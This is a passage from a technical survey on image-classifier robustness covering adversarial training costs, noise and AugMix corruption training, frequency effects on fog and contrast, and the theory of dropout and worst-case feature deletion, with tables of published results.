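| Large vision transformer (Wu and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| MeanSparse (Amini and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| MeanSparse (Amini and colleagues) | ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |
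| Billion-parameter transformer (Wang and colleagues) | ImageNet, 4/255 | 83.9% | 71.0% |

Wang and colleagues trained on more than a billion captioned pictures from the web. The pictures have no class labels, so the loss compares the network's representation of each picture with a fixed text model's representation of its caption, and the attack alters the picture to make the two less similar. The run processed 5.12 billion images at 84 × 84 pixels before short stages at 224 and 336 pixels. It took about 15 times the compute of the previous best. They estimate that using full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have raised that to more than 300 times.

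### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust training usually compare a new network with earlier robust ones and don't report how the same architecture performs with ordinary training. Bunzel made this comparison for all 186 models on RobustBench, subtracting an ordinary network's clean accuracy from each robust network's. The gap depends heavily on the choice of ordinary network. All gaps here are means, in percentage points.

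| Test | Models | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | −7.7 | −3.5 | −4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | −12.0 | −7.6 | −7.9 (41 models) |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | −17.9 | −8.5 | −8.5 (30 models) |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | −29.5 | −17.5 | −14.0 (10 models) |

The comparison with a matched architecture comes closest to isolating the effect of adversarial training, and it gives the range of 3.5 to 17.5 points. But only 90 of the models have a published ordinary accuracy for exactly the same architecture. For another 94, Bunzel used the figure for a related network. For example, WideResNet-70-16, a wide residual network common among the robust models, has no published figure, so Bunzel used the smaller WideResNet-40-8's accuracy of 95.34% on CIFAR-10. Two models have no match at all.

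On CIFAR-100 the proxies seem to have gone wrong. Bunzel puts the top model there, with 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its proxy. That implies a proxy accuracy of 95.34%, which is the CIFAR-10 figure. A comparable network, WideResNet-28-10, gets 80.75% on CIFAR-100 with ordinary training. The mean gap of 17.5 points is therefore probably too large, and the 14.0 from exact matches is a better estimate, though it rests on ten models. (The study's tables are also safer than its figure captions, one of which puts every robust CIFAR-10 model below 64% clean accuracy when the tables give a mean of 87.49%.)

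Another bias has the opposite effect, making the loss of clean accuracy look smaller than it is. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models trained on additional data, which raises clean accuracy, while most of their ordinary counterparts come from older papers that used none. Training the same architecture both ways avoids the problem. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* did this on ImageNet with three sizes of one architecture. They reached 80.36%, 81.71% and 82.65% clean accuracy with ordinary training and lost about 10 points with adversarial training, a little more than Bunzel's average loss on ImageNet.

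The gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary classifiers has narrowed. The average clean accuracy of new robust models rose from 84.56% in 2020 to 91.42% in 2024 on CIFAR-10, and from 60.25% to 77.35% on ImageNet. But on CIFAR-10, the robust model MeanSparse still misclassifies 6.4% of unaltered test images, about thirteen times the 0.5% error rate of the best ordinary classifier.

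## Training for noise, blur and other corruptions

Training against corruptions means altering training images at random, rather than searching for the worst change, and keeping their labels the same. The classifier learns to lower its average loss on the altered images. This would be enough if the designer knew which corruptions the classifier would meet. Designers usually don't know, so the value of a training procedure depends on how much it helps with corruptions that were absent from training.

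Training on one type of corruption can have almost no effect on accuracy under another. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) further trained an ImageNet vision transformer on 10,000 images with either Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise. (They call this adversarial fine-tuning, though it involves no attack.) Training on strong blur raised accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3% but barely changed accuracy on noisy images. Training on noise likewise had almost no effect on accuracy on blurred images.

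Training on a wide range of corruptions carries over better to new ones. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained networks on all the CIFAR-10-C corruptions they could generate except one, then tested them on the one left out. Accuracy on glass blur was 85.0%, up from 56.8% with ordinary training, and accuracy on contrast changes was 90.2%, up from 82.3%. This is partly because most of the omitted types had a close relative in the training set, such as another blur. Accuracy on fog, which had no close relative, rose by less than a point.

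Training on the test corruptions also means the test no longer measures how well the classifier handles unfamiliar corruptions. The main training methods therefore use plain noise, generic image edits, or changes that a program finds by searching for the classifier's weaknesses.

### Gaussian noise on half of each batch

The simplest procedure adds a separate random number, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, to every colour value and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, did this to half the images in each batch and left the other half clean. They started from a 50-layer residual network already trained on ImageNet and tried nine values of σ.

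The best standard deviation (σ) for the Gaussian noise added in training was about 0.5, which is enough to push a mid-grey value out of the allowed range about one time in three, turning it pure black or pure white. Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%, while clean accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. Since ImageNet-C contains Gaussian noise and two similar types, accuracy without the noise category is a fairer measure, and it rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. Drawing σ from a set of five values gave nearly the same overall accuracy but only 45.2% on the corruptions other than noise.

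Earlier attempts had gained less. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) trained a different ImageNet network from scratch, adding noise to every image with σ drawn at random between 0 and 0.4. Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 38.8% to 42.7%. The network's robustness was also narrow. On the most severe Gaussian noise, it scored 57% on images with the noise added directly but 10% on the published JPEG files, although people can barely see the difference.

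### Overfitting to one noise level

Kireev and colleagues found that a network can overfit to the amount of noise as well as the type. They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with noise of σ = 0.05 on every image, then measured its loss on test images at noise levels from 0 to 0.1. The loss was lowest just below 0.05 and higher on both sides. The network did worse on images with less noise because it never saw such images in training.

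Leaving half of each batch clean largely removes the problem on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 80.5% with noise on every image and 85.0% with noise on half of them. The two runs also differ in σ (0.05 and 0.1), because Kireev and colleagues picked the best value for each scheme. The 85.0% beats their best L2 adversarial training, at 83.4%, but the average hides where the lead comes from. Splitting their results by corruption type gives this:

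| Training | All 15 types | 3 noise types | Other 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.6% | 52.9% | 80.1% |
| Noise on every image | 80.5% | 84.6% | 79.4% |
| Noise on half the images | 85.0% | 89.8% | 83.9% |
| L2 adversarial, radius 0.1 | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.8% |

On the twelve corruption types other than noise, adversarial training and training with noise on half the images did equally well. Training with noise on half the images led overall only because some test corruptions resembled the training noise. Training with noise on every image did slightly worse than standard training on those twelve types, so its apparent gain of six points came entirely from the noise types.

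The contrast is sharper on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. Noise on every image lowered corruption accuracy from 47.5% to 46.7%, even at the smallest σ tested, 0.001. Noise on half the images raised it to 55.2% but lowered clean accuracy from 86.6% to 83.8%. Training with noise on half the images also left some overfitting, as the loss still peaked at σ = 0.2, where it was about 1.6 times as high as at σ = 0.45.

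### AugMix

Noise is only one kind of change. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, use ordinary image edits such as rotating, shifting and posterizing (reducing the number of distinct colour values). Applying many edits in a row gives variety but soon ruins the picture. AugMix keeps the sequences short and blends several of them:

```
repeat for 3 chains:
    draw 1, 2 or 3 random edits, each with a random strength
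    apply them in turn to x
x_aug ← average of the 3 results, with random weights summing to 1
m ← random number between 0 and 1
x_augmix ← m · x + (1 − m) · x_aug
```

Suppose a pixel value is 0.6 in the original and 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 after the three chains. With weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the blend is 0.43. If m is 0.4, the final value is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.43, or about 0.50. The last step keeps some of the original in nearly every image, so the label will probably still fit.

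To keep the test corruptions unseen during training, Hendrycks and colleagues used no noise, blur, or edits to contrast, colour, brightness or sharpness. The separation isn't perfect, because posterizing, which they did use, looks rather like JPEG damage, as Rusak and colleagues point out.

Training on blended images, with an extra loss term that rewards consistent predictions across versions of an image, cut the average error of four networks on CIFAR-10-C from 29.0% to 12.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues broke down the results by corruption type for one network, and its error fell for every type at every severity. Most of the gain comes from the blended images. In Kireev and colleagues' experiments, blended images alone raised accuracy on corrupted images from 74.6% to 86.6%, and adding the loss term raised it to 88.6%.

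### Noise learned against the classifier

Gaussian noise is a guess about which noise is worth training on. Rusak and colleagues replaced the guess with a search. A small second network, the generator, turns Gaussian random numbers into noise of a different distribution, and training adjusts its parameters φ to raise the classifier's loss:

min over θ of max over φ of E over (x, y) [ E over δ drawn from p_φ of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

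Here the maximum is outside the expectation over images, so the generator has to learn a single distribution that is harmful across the whole dataset. It processes each pixel separately, so it can't produce patterns that span several pixels, and its output always has the same L2 norm.

Training alternates between updating the classifier and updating the noise generator. Half of each batch is clean, 30% carries noise from the current generator, and 20% carries noise from earlier versions so that the classifier stays robust to that noise. At intervals, a new generator starts from scratch against the current classifier. Without the earlier versions, accuracy on ImageNet-C was about two points lower.

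The generator found noise that fooled the standard network at a median L2 length of about 16, compared with 39.0 for Gaussian noise. Training on Gaussian noise raised the median to 74.8 for Gaussian noise and 31.8 for learned noise. Training against learned noise raised them more, to 136.7 and 95.4.

These are the results on ImageNet-C, all for 50-layer residual networks:

| Training | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C | Without noise types |
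|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.9% | 49.4% | 47.1% |
| Learned noise | 76.0% | 51.1% | 47.7% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 48.3% | 50.4% |
| Learned noise with local patterns, plus stylized images | 74.1% | 52.6% | 50.6% |

Training with Gaussian noise gave most of the improvement. The search added 1.7 points overall and 0.6 on corruptions other than noise, a small gain for a method that needs a second network and a more delicate training loop. AugMix did better on those other corruptions and also raised clean accuracy. The model in the last row was trained with a generator that can make small patterns across neighbouring pixels, some of which look like snow, and on pictures repainted in random artistic styles. It has the best corruption accuracy in the table and the lowest clean accuracy.

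### Adversarially chosen augmentations

Noise generators can't produce blur or a colour cast. Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*, search a much larger set of changes by using a network c that takes an image and returns an image, such as one trained to sharpen low-resolution pictures. With its original weights φ, the network returns something close to what it was trained to produce. If its weights change a little, the output comes out blurred, tinted or distorted. The attack looks for the weight change that most confuses the classifier on each image:

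min over θ of E over (x, y) [ max over δ of ℓ(f_θ(c_{φ+δ}(x)), y) ]

In this formula, δ is a change to the weights of c. In each layer, the L2 norm of the change may be at most a fraction ν of the norm of the layer's weights, but there is no pixel-norm limit on the resulting image. On CIFAR-10, ν = 0.015 gave varied but recognizable images. Like PGD, the search takes gradient steps and projects δ back within its limit. A further check reduces δ if the output looks too unlike the original.

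Calian and colleagues tested which corruptions such a network can imitate by searching for weight changes that would turn clean CIFAR-10 images into their corrupted versions. Two networks could imitate most of the fifteen corruption types well, but not snow or brightness.

The adversarial search alone lowered the average error on CIFAR-10-C from 29.4% to 15.5%. AugMix alone reached 12.3% with the same classifier, and combining the two gave 9.4%. But AugMix combined with DeepAugment, which distorts the weights and activations of image-to-image networks by hand-written random rules, already reached 8.0%. Adding the adversarial search lowered that only to 7.8%, a poor improvement for a method that needs several backward passes through a second network.

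The search helped more on ImageNet, with images reduced to 128 × 128 pixels. Calian and colleagues measured error relative to that of AlexNet, an early image classifier. Adding the search, with four image-to-image networks, to AugMix and DeepAugment lowered relative error from 70.1% to 62.9%, but accuracy on clean images also fell, from 71.6% to 69.3%.

These methods give little protection against an attacker. The best ImageNet combination had 3.9% accuracy under an L∞ attack of radius 1/255, a quarter of the usual radius. The search is adversarial, but it mostly covers different changes from those a pixel attack would make.

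### Whether adversarial training helps

Rusak and colleagues found that published ImageNet classifiers trained against L∞ attacks were less accurate on corrupted images than classifiers trained without them. On ImageNet-C, accuracy fell from 39.2% to 29.1% for a 50-layer network and from 45.0% to 35.0% for a 152-layer one. The drop was largest for fog and contrast corruptions.

Kireev and colleagues objected that such comparisons use classifiers trained for attack benchmarks, without adjusting the radius for corruptions, so they tuned it. On CIFAR-10-C, the 18-layer network scored 74.6% with standard training, 82.7% with adversarial training at L∞ radius 1/255, and 73.8% at the usual 8/255. Testing only the usual radius would therefore suggest that adversarial training doesn't help. A wider network gained about as much at its best radius, improving from 75.6% to 84.8%. At such small radii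 a single attack step is enough, so adversarial training takes about twice the computation of standard training.

The radius was chosen by its score on the test corruptions, which could make the result look better than it should. But repeating the selection with four other corruptions gave the same radius for CIFAR-10.

On larger images, tuning the radius of adversarial training mostly prevents a loss of corruption accuracy and adds little improvement. Accuracy on the corrupted ImageNet-100 images was 47.5% with standard training, 47.7% with L∞ adversarial training and 48.4% with L2. AugMix with its consistency term reached 59.3%. The two groups' findings are compatible, because a radius chosen for attacks harms corruption accuracy, while a smaller one helps a lot on CIFAR-10 and very little on ImageNet-100.

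Small adversarial changes can still improve accuracy when combined with other methods. Kireev and colleagues also perturbed the outputs of the network's inner layers, which approximates an attack limited by perceived similarity but takes less computation. Adding this to AugMix and its consistency term raised accuracy from 88.6% to 89.6% on CIFAR-10-C and from 59.3% to 61.1% on ImageNet-100.

### Why the best radius is small

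Ford and colleagues supply the geometry that explains why such small radii can work. For a linear classifier, only the part of the noise that points straight at the decision boundary matters. That part is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ, however many features the image has. If the boundary is at L2 distance d, the error rate under noise is μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Solving for the distance gives

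d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, d is 0.23. On a CIFAR-10 picture, the noise has a typical length of 5.54, about 24 times d. So a classifier that fails on one noisy copy in a hundred has an adversarial example very close to the original picture, even if there is nothing unusual about its decision boundary.

By the same formula, the benefit of a larger margin against noise shrinks quickly. With σ = 0.05, moving the boundary from a distance of 0.025 to 0.1 cuts the error rate from 31% to 2.3%, and moving it on to 0.5 can remove only the remaining 2.3%. A margin of a couple of standard deviations is therefore enough to prevent most errors from noise, but an attacker with a budget of 0.5 succeeds on every image whose boundary is nearer than 0.5.

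Meanwhile a larger training radius keeps lowering clean accuracy, and a classifier that gets the clean image wrong will seldom get the foggy one right. Kireev and colleagues' results for L2 adversarial training on CIFAR-10-C show both effects:

| Training radius (L2) | All 15 types | Impulse noise | Brightness | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.6% | 51.5% | 93.3% | 88.5% |
| 0.01 | 78.2% | 58.7% | 93.2% | 86.7% |
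| 0.1 | 83.4% | 75.1% | 92.0% | 77.5% |
| 0.5 | 79.4% | 79.7% | 85.4% | 61.5% |
| 1 | 73.7% | 75.0% | 79.0% | 54.1% |

Brightness changes barely affect the standard network, so the brightness column roughly follows clean accuracy. Impulse noise damages the standard network badly, and training at a radius of 0.5, which RobustBench uses for attacks, handles it best. The average is best at 0.1, a compromise between corruption types with different best radii.

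Ford and colleagues compared noise levels with the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find, and most test images lay close to the linear prediction even though networks aren't linear. The adversarially trained network departed from the prediction most, with boundaries farther away than its errors in noise implied.

They also used a theorem that holds for any classifier, linear or not. If a share μ of an image's noisy copies are misclassified, and μ is below one half, then at least half of all the noisy copies lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of a misclassified input. The theorem concerns noisy copies, so it doesn't prove that the clean image has an adversarial example nearby. For that they relied on measurements, which included an exception. An adversarially trained network on MNIST withstood small attacks better than a standard one but did no better in noise.

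Errors on noisy images are hard to eliminate. One network trained on CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ up to 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on its noisy training images but 77.5% on noisy test images. Noise training also slightly improves robustness to attacks. Rusak and colleagues tested this at an L∞ radius of 0.001, about one-sixteenth of the standard radius for ImageNet. Noise training raised accuracy from 18.1% to 28.1%, while an adversarially trained network reached 58.5%.

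### Why fog and contrast get worse

In the last table, accuracy on fog falls from the first step, and accuracy on contrast changes follows the same pattern. Yin and colleagues explain these losses in terms of frequency. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients of light and dark (low frequencies) to fine detail (high frequencies). Photographs have most of their energy in the low frequencies. Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly across all frequencies, so it has a much larger share in fine detail than a photograph does, whereas fog and contrast changes mainly alter the low frequencies.

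A network trained on noise learns to ignore fine detail and rely on broad patterns. This helps unless something disturbs those patterns. Adversarial training has a similar effect. When Yin and colleagues added noise restricted to the lowest frequencies, the standard network made less than half as many errors as the networks trained on Gaussian noise or attacks.

Their most telling comparison uses neither noise nor attacks in training. They put a filter in front of a network to remove the fine detail, and the accuracies on CIFAR-10-C moved in the same directions:

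| Training | Shot noise | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.7% | 90.0% | 82.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 92.3% | 71.9% | 57.0% |
| Adversarial | 82.8% | 72.6% | 77.0% |
| Filter removing fine detail | 74.5% | 81.9% | 69.2% |
| AutoAugment | 78.3% | 94.6% | 95.3% |

Yin and colleagues tested AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image edits, after removing its brightness and contrast edits. It improved the results in all three columns, so a model can become more robust without losing accuracy on fog. That loss comes from training on noise or attacks, and even adversarial training can avoid most of it. In Kireev and colleagues' tests, a variant that keeps separate normalization statistics for clean and attacked images scored 88.2% on fog, almost the same as standard training, although it still lost eight points on contrast.

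Training on noise with the same frequencies as a corruption doesn't always help against that corruption. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same frequencies as fog, its accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail because photographs contain relatively little of it, but can't ignore broad patterns without losing most of the picture. Fog's low contrast may be another, simpler reason. It shrinks every difference between pixels, including the differences that identify the object, and a network trained to treat weak signals as noise could easily discard them.

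### Larger and newer models

Most of these experiments used residual networks that are small by current standards. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) lists failure rates on ImageNet-C for larger models, which can be compared with each other but not with the error rates above. The average failure rate was 39.3% for a 50-layer residual network and 21.3% for a large vision transformer trained on a bigger version of ImageNet. For two sizes of model trained to match pictures with captions on the same two-billion-image dataset, the rates were 33.3% for the smaller and 22.0% for the larger.

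More training data reduced failures less than a larger model did. One architecture had a failure rate of 38.4% after training on 400 million captioned pictures, and a near-identical one had 37.5% after training on two billion. Training on a different dataset gave 35.6%, so the choice of pictures seems to matter at least as much as their number. Larger models don't solve the problem, since even the best model in the list had a failure rate of 40.8% at the highest corruption severity.

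The vision transformer that Gao and colleagues studied improved on the corruption it was trained on but not on the other, so the old warning about narrow training still holds. Unlike the CIFAR-10 networks trained with noise on every image, it showed almost no loss elsewhere. This may be because the extra training was light, with 10,000 images and at most ten epochs. The test set of 1,000 images would also miss a loss of a point or so. Gao and colleagues did not test fog or contrast, the two corruptions most likely to reveal a loss.

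AugMix remains a standard baseline. *AR2* (Zhang, Wang and Zhao, 2025) reports a 28% lower corruption error than AugMix on CIFAR-10-C, by training networks to attend to the same regions in clean and corrupted images. But it trains a separate network for each of the fifteen test corruptions, on images with that corruption, while AugMix uses one network for all fifteen and trains it on none of them. The two scores therefore don't measure the same ability. The *AR2* result is useful when the corruption is known in advance, for example when a camera's images have motion blur and no other corruption.

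## What random masking and dropout teach a classifier

Noise and blur alter the features of an input, while a mask removes some of them. Features go missing when a sensor fails or someone leaves a form field blank. Training can imitate this with little extra computation by hiding a random part of each training input and keeping the label. As with noise training, the aim is a low average loss. The classifier learns to rely less on any single feature, which helps a lot when features go missing but does little against an attacker who changes every pixel slightly.

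### Types of mask and dropout

| Method | What it removes | Usual amount | Rescaling | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input dropout | Single features, independently | 20% | Divide the rest by 1 − p | Zero |
| Pixel mask | Whole pixels, with all their colour values | Tuned to the expected loss of pixels | None if pixels will really be missing | Zero or grey |
| Cutout | One square at a random place | 16 × 16 pixels on CIFAR-10 | None | Zero, after centring the data |
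| Patch mask | Random cells of a grid | No settled rate | None | Zero |
| Hidden-unit dropout | Units inside the network | 50% | Divide the rest by 1 − p | Zero |

The rates for dropout come from Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, who often got the best results by dropping 20% of the inputs and 50% of the hidden units. (Their p is the probability of keeping a unit. Here p is the probability of dropping it.)

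Dropping units lowers the total that reaches the next layer, so dropout scales up the surviving values to compensate. With a dropout probability p of 0.2, an input value of 0.6 becomes 0 one time in five and 0.75 otherwise, which averages 0.6. The original version leaves the surviving values unchanged and multiplies the weights by 1 − p after training, which has the same effect. In both versions, the network keeps all its units in ordinary use after training.

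Scaling up the unmasked features during training makes sense if the classifier will later receive complete inputs. If some features will be missing then too, the rest will arrive at their normal size, and the network will have trained on larger values than it receives.

Hidden-unit dropout is meant to reduce overfitting. It leaves the input complete, so it doesn't train the network to handle missing features. On MNIST, Srivastava and colleagues' first dropout network had 1.35% error, compared with 1.60% for a smaller standard network without dropout. Training with dropout typically took two to three times as long, because each update trains a different random part of the network.

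*Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout* (2017) describes cutout, which sets a fixed-size square around a randomly chosen pixel to zero and lets the square hang over the image's edge. On CIFAR-10, a 16 × 16 square covers 25% of the image when it lies fully inside, as little as 6% in a corner, and 19% on average. Allowing the overhang was critical for good accuracy, though keeping the square inside and masking only half the images worked about as well. Both variants let the network train on some complete or nearly complete images, much as Rusak and colleagues left half of each batch free of noise.

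The best mask size varies between datasets. *Avoiding Overfitting* (2022), a survey, gives 16 × 16 pixels for CIFAR-10, 8 × 8 for CIFAR-100 and 20 × 20 for SVHN, although all three contain 32 × 32 images. These sizes gave the best accuracy on complete images, so they are a poor guide to how large an obstruction a classifier will tolerate.

The value that replaces masked inputs also matters. Zero is black in an image scaled from 0 to 1, but it is the average colour once the data have been centred, which is why cutout works best on centred data. In a list of word counts, zero means the word is absent. In a table, it may be a real value, such as an account balance, and a model that fills gaps with zero can't distinguish a real zero from a missing value. Some tabular models therefore learn a separate marker for "missing" in each column.

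### The effect on a linear classifier

Take a linear classifier with score Σ w_i x_i and apply input dropout with rescaling. Each feature gets a random multiplier ξ_i, which is 0 with probability p and 1/(1 − p) otherwise. Its mean is 1. The mean of its square is (1 − p) · 1/(1 − p)², or 1/(1 − p), so its variance is 1/(1 − p) − 1 = p/(1 − p). The multipliers are independent, so their contributions to the variance add up:

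variance of the score = p/(1 − p) · Σ (w_i x_i)²

The factor p/(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.2, the usual rate for inputs, and 1 at p = 0.5. For a given score, the sum is smallest when all the features contribute equally.

For example, suppose the margin on some image is 4. In one classifier, a single feature contributes all of it, and in another, four features contribute 1 each. At p = 0.5, the first margin is either 0 or 8, with equal probability. The second can be 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8, and is usually near the middle.

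| | One feature | Four features |
|---|---|---|
| Margin on the complete input | 4 | 4 |
| Loss on the complete input | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Variance of the margin at p = 0.5 | 16 | 4 |
| Chance that nothing is left | 1 in 2 | 1 in 16 |
| Average loss at p = 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.08 |

Larger weights can't bring the first classifier's average loss below 0.35, because its margin is 0 half the time whatever the weight. The loss can fall further only if the classifier uses other features that indicate the class, provided that the data contain them.

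### Dropout as a penalty on the weights

Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, turned this into a general result for generalised linear models. These models, which include logistic regression (the linear classifier with cross-entropy loss), predict the label from a weighted sum of the features. For them, the average loss under dropout equals the ordinary loss plus a penalty that doesn't depend on the labels. For logistic regression the penalty is approximately

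½ · p/(1 − p) · Σ over examples n of q_n(1 − q_n) · Σ over features i of w_i² x_ni²

where q_n is the predicted probability of one of the two classes. The last sum is the variance term from before. The factor q_n(1 − q_n) measures how sharply the loss curves at that score, and it is largest when the classifier is undecided.

The approximation is rough for confident predictions. In the example above, it gives penalties of 0.14 and 0.04, while the true increases in loss are 0.33 and 0.06. It ranks the two classifiers correctly but understates the difference between them. Wager and colleagues also found that it underestimates the penalty when the classifier is very confident.

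An ordinary L2 penalty applies to a large weight no matter how often its feature appears. Dropout penalizes the weight only on examples where the feature is present, so a rare feature can keep a large weight if the predictions are confident whenever it appears. Wager and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 50 useful features, each active 4% of the time, among 1,000 useless ones. On test examples with an active useful feature, dropout reached 73% accuracy and an L2 penalty reached 66%. Over all test examples, dropout led by only two points, 55% to 53%.

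Putting large weights on rare words helps in classifying documents, where one unusual word can settle the topic, but it can be a weakness in security. If a spam filter puts a large weight on a rare word that appears only in legitimate mail, a spammer who discovers the word can add it to every message. Dropout removes words during training but never adds new ones, so it doesn't simulate this attack.

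According to *Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models* (2024), averaging over dropout in a network with one hidden layer leads to a penalty on the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. Srivastava and colleagues found no simple equivalent penalty for deeper networks.

### The adversary in the minimax theorem

*Dropout Training is Distributionally Robust Optimal* (Blanchet, Kang and colleagues, 2020) proves a theorem about a game against an adversary much weaker than PGD, though its title could suggest that dropout defends against attacks.

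In this game the adversary multiplies each feature x_i by a random number ξ_i and chooses the distribution of that number. Each ξ_i must lie between 0 and 1/(1 − p) and have mean 1. The multipliers must also be independent of each other, of the input and of the label. Training then solves

min over w of max over Q of E over (x, y) [ E over ξ drawn from Q of ℓ(w·(x ⊙ ξ), y) ]

where Q is the adversary's choice. Blanchet and colleagues proved that for generalised linear models the worst Q is dropout noise, whatever the weights are. Minimising the dropout loss therefore solves the whole problem.

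The proof relies on the loss being a convex (upward-curving) function of the score, so moving probability from the middle of an interval to its ends, without changing the mean, can only raise the average loss. For the one-feature classifier with margin 4 and p = 0.5, the multiplier lies between 0 and 2. The average loss is 0.018 if the multiplier is always 1, 0.10 if it is uniform between 0 and 2, and 0.35 if it is always 0 or 2.

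The theorem gives a guarantee against measurement error. If p is 0.2 and each sensor independently multiplies its reading by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2 that averages 1, the expected loss on the distorted training data can't exceed the dropout loss. The guarantee doesn't cover plain deletion, because a multiplier that is 0 or 1 has a mean below 1. For it to apply, the user would have to rescale the surviving features as in training.

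Blanchet and colleagues also propose setting p to c/√n for n training examples, with c chosen so that the training loss exceeds the true loss with a stated probability, such as 95%. With a hundred times as much data, p falls to a tenth of its value. That is reasonable for limiting overfitting, but it doesn't suit a sensor that fails 20% of the time, because the failure rate doesn't depend on the amount of training data.

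PGD differs from the adversary in the theorem mainly in that it computes a separate change for each image, using the label and the classifier's gradients. The theorem's adversary sets the odds once for the whole dataset, and the change to each image is then random. PGD can also brighten a black pixel, which the theorem's adversary can't do because it only multiplies pixel values, and black is zero.

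The earlier linear CIFAR-10 classifier, with 3,072 weights of size 0.01, shows how dropout differs from an attack. On a picture whose features all equal 0.5, dropout at p = 0.5 shifts the score with a standard deviation of 0.28. If the margin is 0.8, the prediction changes about once in 500 draws. The L∞ attack at 8/255 lowers the margin by 0.96, so it succeeds every time, even though a person would notice it far less than the loss of half the picture.

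### Why random masks do little against L∞ attacks

Masking the attacked image doesn't remove the attack on average. Without rescaling, the expected score of m ⊙ (x + δ) is

(1 − p) · (w·x + w·δ)

so the mask shrinks the signal and the perturbation by the same factor. In the example, the margin of 0.8 and the attack of −0.96 become 0.40 and −0.48 at p = 0.5, and the sum is still negative. Rescaling restores both to their original size. (A vote over many masks at prediction time is a different matter, especially for changes confined to a few pixels.)

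Training with masks might still help by changing the weights. Suppose all features equal 1, and compare one weight of 4 with four weights of 1. This is how much of the margin of 4 each change can remove:

| Change | One weight of 4 | Four weights of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the most useful feature | 4 | 1 |
| L2 attack, radius 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| L∞ attack, radius 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

Spreading the weight helps against deletion and L2 attacks. It makes no difference to the L∞ attack, because that attack's effect depends on the L1 norm of the weights, which is 4 in both cases.

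Dropout can make a classifier less robust when features differ in size. Let x be (1, 0.1), with a margin of 4. The weights (4, 0) put everything on the first feature, while (2, 20) make both features contribute 2. Dropout favours the second choice because it halves the variance of the margin from 16 to 8. But the L1 norm of the weights rises from 4 to 22, so an L∞ attack of radius 0.2 reduces the margin by 4.4 instead of 0.8, and the prediction becomes wrong. The example is contrived, but dropout does nothing to prevent it, because its penalty depends on the products w_i x_i, while the effect of an attack of a given radius depends only on the weights.

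These calculations are exact only for linear classifiers. They don't rule out some benefit in a deep network, but they give no reason to expect much from masks unless training also includes attacks.

### Training against the worst deletion

Defending against an attacker who chooses which features to delete requires a different training objective. In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) let the attacker delete K features from each example. Against a linear classifier, the attacker does the most damage by deleting the K features that contribute most to the margin, which are easy to find because feature i contributes y·w_i·x_i. If the contributions are 3, 1, 1 and −1, the margin is 4, and deleting one feature can reduce it to 1. If they are 1, 1, 1 and 1, the margin is also 4, but deleting one feature only reduces it to 3.

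Training minimises the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), after the worst deletion, plus an L2 penalty on the weights. Globerson and Roweis rewrote this as a quadratic program, which standard software can solve exactly, whereas PGD may miss the worst change. However, the number of variables is proportional to the number of examples times the number of features, so the program was practical for only about a thousand of each.

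"Nightmare at Test Time" trains a linear classifier to withstand the deletion of whichever K pixels in each image hurt it most. The experiments used pairs of MNIST digits that are easy to confuse, with 50 training examples per digit and up to 150 of the 784 pixels deleted at random from the test images. The classifier lost less accuracy than a standard support vector machine, which uses the same loss and penalty but trains without deletions. For 4 against 7 with 50 random deletions, the best K was 25, which makes sense because 25 well-chosen deletions can do as much damage as many more random ones.

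If K is too large, the simulated attacker can change an image so much that its label is no longer correct. With K = 50, it removed the strokes that distinguish an 8 from a 5, and the result looked very much like a 5, but the training label was still 8.

In *Marginalizing Corrupted Features* (2014), van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues calculated the expected loss over all possible masks, or an upper bound on it, instead of sampling masks one at a time. This average-case training cut a logistic classifier's error by 60% on MNIST with half the test pixels randomly deleted. It also beat Globerson and Roweis's earlier method at every deletion level.

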